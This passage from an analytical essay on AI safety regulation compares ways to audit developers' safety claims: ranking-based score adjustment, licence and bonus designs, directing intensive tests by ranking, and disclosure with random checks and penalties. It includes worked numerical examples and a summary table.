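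An honest ranking can make the scores more accurate without making decisions safer. Suppose the tests give A, B and C raw scores of 9, 4 and 7, although B deserves a 6 and C a 3. With the true ranking, the regulator pools the last two scores and gives each system a 5.5. The total squared error falls from 20 to 6.5, but C still passes. Squared error penalizes overrating a system as much as underrating it by the same amount, whereas a safety regulator would usually much rather delay a safe system than approve a dangerous one.

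### A convex reward pays for uneven safety

The payoffs that make a developer rank honestly also affect how it spends its safety budget. If the payoff is the sum of the squared scores, a developer whose three systems score 9, 6 and 3 earns 126, while one whose three systems all score 6 earns 108, although the average score is the same. Improving the best system from 9 to 10 would add 19 to the payoff, while improving the worst from 3 to 4 would add only 7. If the two improvements cost the same, the developer will work on the best system, even though it needs the work least.

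This is a poor incentive if most of the danger comes from the least safe system. But the regulator can't simply reward developers for making their systems equally safe instead. When the tests make no errors, a reversed ranking makes systems with true scores of 9, 6 and 3 look like three systems with true scores of 6. Any reward that is higher for 6, 6, 6 than for 9, 6, 3 therefore gives the developer a reason to reverse its ranking.

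A straight-line payoff avoids both problems but gives the developer no reason to rank carefully.

Adding a bonus to a licensing scheme, proportional to the sum of the squared adjusted scores, can deter a developer from lying, but no fixed bonus is large enough in every case. In the main example, lying gets a third system approved but reduces the sum of squares by 18, so a large enough bonus would deter the lie. But if the true scores are 9, 5.5 and 4.5, swapping the last two systems in the reported ranking gives them both a 5. All three then pass, and the sum of squares falls by only 0.5. The closer two scores on opposite sides of the pass mark are to it, the larger the bonus has to be.

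It would be safer to license systems on their raw scores and use the adjusted scores only for the bonus. The developer's ranking then can't affect the licence, and even a small bonus gives a developer that knows the true order a reason to report it. But the regulator can't use the ranking to correct errors in the scores that decide the licence. If developers expected the regulator to start using it that way, they would lose their reason to be honest.

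### When every system or test has to be passed

Requiring a developer to pass everything causes problems even without a ranking. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies AI providers who know more about their models than the regulator, who sees only noisy test results. It seems to be the closest published work to a ranking-based safety audit. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that ties its income to its test results. The regulator wants every compliant provider to make a profit on average and every non-compliant provider to make none.

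Suppose a rule requires a model to average more than 5 on each of two tasks. One model scores 9 and 3, and another scores 3 and 9, so both fail. If the provider sends each request to one of the two models at random, its service averages 6 on each task and complies with the rule, although neither model has improved.

The regulator can't design licences that treat all three correctly. Under any licence, the mixture's expected income is the average of what the two failing models would earn, so if neither of them can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, even though it complies.

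Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only if every mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary). Requiring a pass on every task often violates this condition. The regulator can satisfy it by treating all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but this excludes some providers who meet the original requirement.

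You-Rank-We-Rank offers a partial solution for a ranking with a pass mark. Its rule gives each system the lowest raw score among its own and those of the systems ranked above it, so a system passes only if all of these scores reach the mark. In the main example, the true ranking still gives 9, 6 and 3, but the reversed one now gives 3, 3 and 3. This is the simplest form of sequential review, except that the tests are already complete. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues therefore implies that a developer that wants as many passes as possible will rank honestly if the test errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

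This is also an inference, and the rule has the same drawbacks as sequential review. Wrongly failing one system can block safe systems ranked below it, and the regulator would have to make the ranking compulsory. The regulator might accept these drawbacks to avoid approving unsafe systems, but the rule still can't correct tests that overrate every system.

### Using the ranking to direct tests

An auditor could instead leave the scores unchanged and use the ranking to decide where to look more closely, much as Su and colleagues recommend for peer review.

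Suppose one of three systems has a serious flaw. A basic test finds it 30% of the time and an intensive test 90% of the time, but the auditor can run only one intensive test and must give the other two systems the basic test. If the auditor chooses the system for the intensive test at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 50%. If the developer honestly ranks the flawed system last and the auditor tests that one intensively, the chance rises to 90%.

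However, a developer that knows this rule will rank the flawed system higher, which reduces the chance to 30%. Testing the top-ranked system intensively would remove this incentive, but if developers were honest, the auditor would use its best test on the safest system.

Running intensive tests wherever the developer's ranking disagrees with the basic tests is no better. If the basic tests overrate a dangerous system's safety, an honest low ranking creates a disagreement and triggers an intensive test. A developer that can predict the basic scores can avoid this by ranking the system where those scores will place it. The rule therefore discourages honesty when the basic tests are wrong, which is when the developer's knowledge would be most useful.

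The auditor can restore the incentive by also testing some of the higher-ranked systems and penalising a developer that has misplaced a flawed one. Suppose the discovery of a flaw costs the developer 10 in delays, and it pays an additional penalty *F* if it hadn't ranked the flawed system last. The auditor always tests the last system intensively and each of the others with probability *p*. An honest developer loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, so honesty is at least as good when

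(0.3 + 0.6*p*) × (10 + *F*) ≥ 9.

If *p* is zero, the penalty has to be at least 20. If *p* is 0.2, a penalty of about 11.4 is enough, and the auditor runs 1.4 intensive tests on average. The developer's payoff from high or low scores no longer has to be convex, but the penalty also falls on developers that misranked a system by mistake. Reducing the cost of flaws in the lowest-ranked system would have a similar effect to raising the penalty and be fairer to developers that are unsure of the ranking.

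### Disclosure with random checks

A regulator who needs to know whether a system meets a fixed standard can ask the developer directly and then check its answers. For example, the developer might report that the system blocked 95% of attacks in a particular test, and the auditor could repeat that test.

The threat of a penalty for false claims only works if the claims are specific enough to be false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. About 75% had safety-specific fields, but these often contained only a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of any testing. An auditor can't refute such a warning, so the threat of a penalty has no effect.

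Developers can also refuse to show the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other industries. If the auditor treats missing evidence as a failed test, a developer with good results will want to show them. This rule is harder to apply when the developer has a plausible security reason for refusing, so the researchers propose independent mediation to settle such disputes quickly.

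How often random checks expose a lie depends on the auditor's access. At AAL-1, auditors accept most company statements, so more audits at this level would do little to deter deliberate deception. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the developer's tests and can discover that it published only the favourable results. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and paying them rewards, which could expose lies in areas that the auditor didn't sample.

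Capped fines may be too small to deter a company that gains a lot from an early release. Suppose a false safety claim is worth $200 million to the developer and the largest possible fine is $10 million. If audits are perfect and the regulator takes back the gain from any lie it catches, it has to audit about 95% of claims to deter lying. If audits instead catch 60% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest claims, even auditing every claim isn't enough unless the cap is at least $160 million. If the developer has already earned the $200 million and can keep it, it comes out $190 million ahead even when it is certain to be caught.

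The regulator should therefore check important claims before release, when it can still prevent the developer from gaining by a false claim by refusing permission. The threat of refusal may deter the developer much more than any fine, but only if the developer believes the regulator would carry it out.

Random checks are also a weak defence against catastrophic harm. A penalty can deter a developer from lying, but not from mistakenly believing that a dangerous system is safe. Suppose one claim in 100 is false for either reason, and each false claim has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. An unchecked claim then has an expected cost of $10 million, about ten times the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. If the audit has a 60% chance of exposing a false claim in time, it prevents $6 million of expected damage.

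With figures like these, the regulator should check every claim this serious and sample only the less serious ones. A shortage of qualified auditors might prevent this, but the price of the audits wouldn't justify leaving such claims unchecked.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Required payoff | Required evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic Mechanism, with decisions based on adjusted scores | Convex and the same for every system, or another Schur-convex payoff | A complete list of systems, comparable raw scores and exchangeable errors | With a pass mark, a false ranking can get an unsafe system approved |
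| Lowest score at or above each place in the ranking | The number of systems that pass | As above, with independent errors from the same distribution | One mistaken failure also blocks every system ranked below |
| Licences based on raw scores, with a convex bonus for adjusted scores | The bonus is the only thing that depends on the ranking | As for the Isotonic Mechanism | The ranking can't correct licensing decisions, and the bonus rewards uneven safety |
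| Ranking that directs intensive tests | Expected loss from hiding a flawed system is at least as large as from ranking it last | Intensive tests that reveal flaws, including some tests of higher-ranked systems | Without those extra tests and penalties, the developer ranks its weakest system too high |
| Disclosure with random checks and penalties | Expected loss from discovery is at least as large as the gain from lying | Specific claims and enough access to establish whether they are true | Fines are too small, audits miss lies, or the developer is honestly wrong |
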